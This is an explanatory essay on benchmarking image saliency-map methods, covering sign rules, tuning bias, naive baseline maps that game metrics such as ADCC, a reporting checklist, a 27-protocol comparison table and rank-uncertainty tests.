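Discarding negative values from a plain gradient map removes dark pixels that support the answer. People who prefer fitted rules can argue that a benchmark that does this tests a version of the method that no competent user would choose. Researchers who compare classifiers don't force every network to use the same learning rate, and they shouldn't force every saliency method to use the same rule.

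With fitted rules, trying more settings raises the best score even when none of them is better. Suppose two methods are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher tries one setting for the first method and nine for the second, then reports the best result for each. If the errors are independent, the second method scores 0.03 higher on average. The errors of settings tested on the same images would be partly correlated, so the real advantage would usually be smaller, but 0.03 is several times LIME's lead over XRAI at the highest threshold in the skin-lesion benchmark.

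Choosing the settings on one set of data and scoring them on another removes this bias, because a setting that did well by chance on the first set has no advantage on the second. This would also have helped BackX. A method that gets more tuning can still end up with better settings, so every method also needs a similar number of trials.

A benchmark can also apply the same sign rule to every method and still put unequal effort into setting them up. Klein and colleagues tuned the methods by eye on five examples, partly to avoid fitting them to the metrics. They gave LIME only 10 altered copies of each photograph from which to score 196 patches. They fitted LIME's linear model with lasso regression, which can normally give non-zero weights to no more patches than it has samples, so at least 186 patches would have tied at zero. LIME's average faithfulness rank on photographs, 14.7 out of 17,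 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a reasonable number of copies. They checked other settings for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, but not for LIME.

A benchmark is fairest when the researcher chooses the question first and then a sign rule that fits it. Absolute values suit a plain gradient if the question is which pixels the output is sensitive to. If the question is which pixels raised the output compared with a black image, positive scores suit Integrated Gradients, but a plain gradient does not measure this under any sign rule. The benchmark can still include the plain gradient, as long as the researcher says that the gradient was designed to measure something else.

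### Naive maps with good scores

Even a carefully chosen protocol may reward maps that contain no information. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, using three naive maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One map was random noise. Another was 1 everywhere except for one pixel at 0. The third was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, and these two pixels stop normalisation from changing the rest.

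The half-valued map did about as well as real maps on two metrics. One was Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the model loses. Multiplying by 0.5 only makes the picture fainter, so the model may still recognise it. The other metric, ADCC, was meant to catch such tricks. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

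Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map of the masked image, and complexity is roughly the map's average value. A map that is always 0.5 at every pixel has a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.5. If its average drop is 0.1, its ADCC is 0.73. A real map with a coherency of 0.8, a complexity of 0.3 and an average drop of 0.3 also gets 0.73.

Min–max normalisation turns a map with one pixel at +1, one at −1 and zeros everywhere else into exactly the half-valued map. A gradient map with a few extreme scores of each sign would give a similar result, so a benchmark that rescales signed maps before computing ADCC may give them higher scores because of their grey background.

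Domeniconi and colleagues replaced Average Drop in the formula with ROAD, which compares the model's output after removing the least relevant pixels with its output after removing the most relevant ones. Nearly all pixels in the half-valued map are tied, so their removal order is arbitrary and the difference should be close to zero. ROAD and the revised formula both gave all three naive maps low scores. But ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so it gives a sharp map and a blurred one the same score if they rank the pixels identically.

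### What a checklist can catch

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps. Two items cover evaluation directly. Authors should report at least one randomisation check, which may use random weights or a model trained on shuffled labels, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Other items cover the reporting of random seeds and variance estimates, the known failures that apply to the setting, and whether the scores are signed, absolute, clipped, smoothed or thresholded.

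Both benchmarks measure faithfulness and stability, but neither includes a randomisation check among its metrics. The checklist would reveal this omission, but not whether a ranking depends on the sign rule, because authors only have to state the rule they used. It is also easy to adopt a sign rule implicitly. The survey, for example, defines insertion and deletion tests by the magnitude of the attribution, which implies absolute values, and recommends these tests as measures of faithfulness.

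### A procedure for comparing methods

**State the question the map should answer.** This settles some choices before anyone has seen a score:

| Question | Choice it settles |
|---|---|
| Which pixels raised the output, compared with a stated baseline? | Positive scores |
| To which pixels is the output sensitive? | Absolute scores |
| Do the trigger's pixels rank highest? | Top-M selection |
| Can a user who doesn't know the region's size find its boundary? | A threshold set without using that size |
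| Can a user draw a box round the object? | Box overlap |

The researcher fixes the remaining choices on held-out data, giving every method the same list of options and the same number of trials, then freezes the settings. For LIME and other sampling methods, the researcher should also find out how many samples it takes for the map to stop changing. In a backdoor benchmark, the final test needs new triggers as well as new images, and preferably new models. Feature ablation's score roughly doubled when a trigger happened to match its grid, and a grid fitted to one trigger would keep that advantage on new images with the same trigger.

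**Include maps that ignore the model.** Each one catches a different problem:

- A random map gives the score expected by chance. With top-M selection and a region that covers a share $t$ of the image, its IoU is about $t/(2-t)$, or 0.10 for a region that covers 18 per cent.
- A blank map catches measures that reward faintness. Its pixels are all tied, so the code should break ties at random and must not divide by the map's maximum, which is zero.
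- A centred box shows how much a method could gain from the way people frame photographs. Such a box beat CAM in one ImageNet comparison.
- An edge detector shows whether outlines in the image are enough for a good score.

The half-valued map is worth adding whenever a metric uses the size of the scores and not just their order. If a naive map beats most of the methods, the protocol probably can't rank them. The researcher should still publish that protocol's results, since dropping protocols after seeing which method won would again let the researcher choose protocols by their results, which the held-out data was used to prevent.

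Benchmarks should report results for every combination of the choices still in dispute. This adds little computation, because computing the maps usually takes the most, and the same maps can be reused for every combination.

### Two maps under 27 protocols

The 36-pixel maps from the opening example illustrate such a report. Method A is the gradient map, with mixed signs and two stray pixels, and method B is the all-positive occlusion map. The 27 protocols cover every combination of three sign rules (signed, positive only, absolute), three selection rules (the top four pixels, a threshold of 0.5, a threshold of 0.25) and three overlap measures (pixels, a box around everything selected, a box around the largest connected segment). All protocols divide each map by its maximum and count pixels that touch at a corner as connected. Each cell gives the leading method, followed by the IoU of A and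 of B.

| Sign rule | Selection | Pixels | Box, everything | Box, largest segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Top 4 | B (0.33, 0.60) | B (0.11, 0.67) | A (1.00, 0.67) |
| Signed | 0.5 | B (0.33, 0.40) | B (0.11, 0.40) | A (1.00, 0.40) |
| Signed | 0.25 | B (0.33, 0.80) | B (0.11, 0.67) | A (1.00, 0.67) |
| Positive only | All three | As signed | As signed | As signed |
| Absolute | Top 4 | A (1.00, 0.60) | A (1.00, 0.67) | A (1.00, 0.67) |
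| Absolute | 0.5 | A (0.67, 0.40) | B (0.11, 0.40) | A (1.00, 0.40) |
| Absolute | 0.25 | B (0.67, 0.80) | B (0.11, 0.67) | A (1.00, 0.67) |

If $P$ is the set of protocols and $s_A(p)$ is A's score under protocol $p$, the share in which A beats B is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[s_A(p) > s_B(p)\big]$$

with a tie counting as half. A wins 12 of the 27, or 44 per cent. A useful report would add where those wins occur: A wins all nine protocols that box the largest segment, but only three of the other 18, all of them with absolute scores. It would also give the gaps, since a lead of 0.07 and a lead of 0.60 count equally in the share.

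A's 44 per cent share of wins depends on which protocols are on the list. Someone chose them rather than drawing them at random from a larger population, so the share is not the probability that A is the better method. The positive-only rule gives the same results as the signed rule here, so including both counts the same evidence twice. Without the positive-only rule, A wins 9 of 18, or 50 per cent. If we keep all three sign rules but leave out the box round the largest segment, A wins 3 of 18, or 17 per cent. If pixels that touch only at a corner don't count as connected, A's share of the full 27 drops to 22 per cent.

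Winning under all 27 protocols would not count as 27 independent confirmations, because every protocol scores the same two maps and an unusual image or model would affect all the scores.

### Uncertainty in the ranks

The share measures sensitivity to the protocol but not sampling error. To measure sampling error, the researcher can randomly draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, and rank all the methods on that sample. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range of ranks for each method. Every method and protocol should use the same resampled images, so that an unusually hard sample isn't mistaken for a difference between methods.

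Resampling images can't show how the ranking would change on another network. For that, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each network and used a Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different only if their average ranks differ by more than

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of networks, and $q$ is a constant that depends on $k$ and the significance level. With 11 methods, eight networks and $q = 3.22$, the critical difference is 5.34 ranks, nearly half of the 11 ranks. In the pointing game, the test could separate SmoothGrad from only two methods, the plain gradient and gradient times input. Halving the critical difference would take 32 networks. Two of the eight networks were different sizes of EfficientViT, so the benchmark probably contained less independent evidence than the formula assumes.
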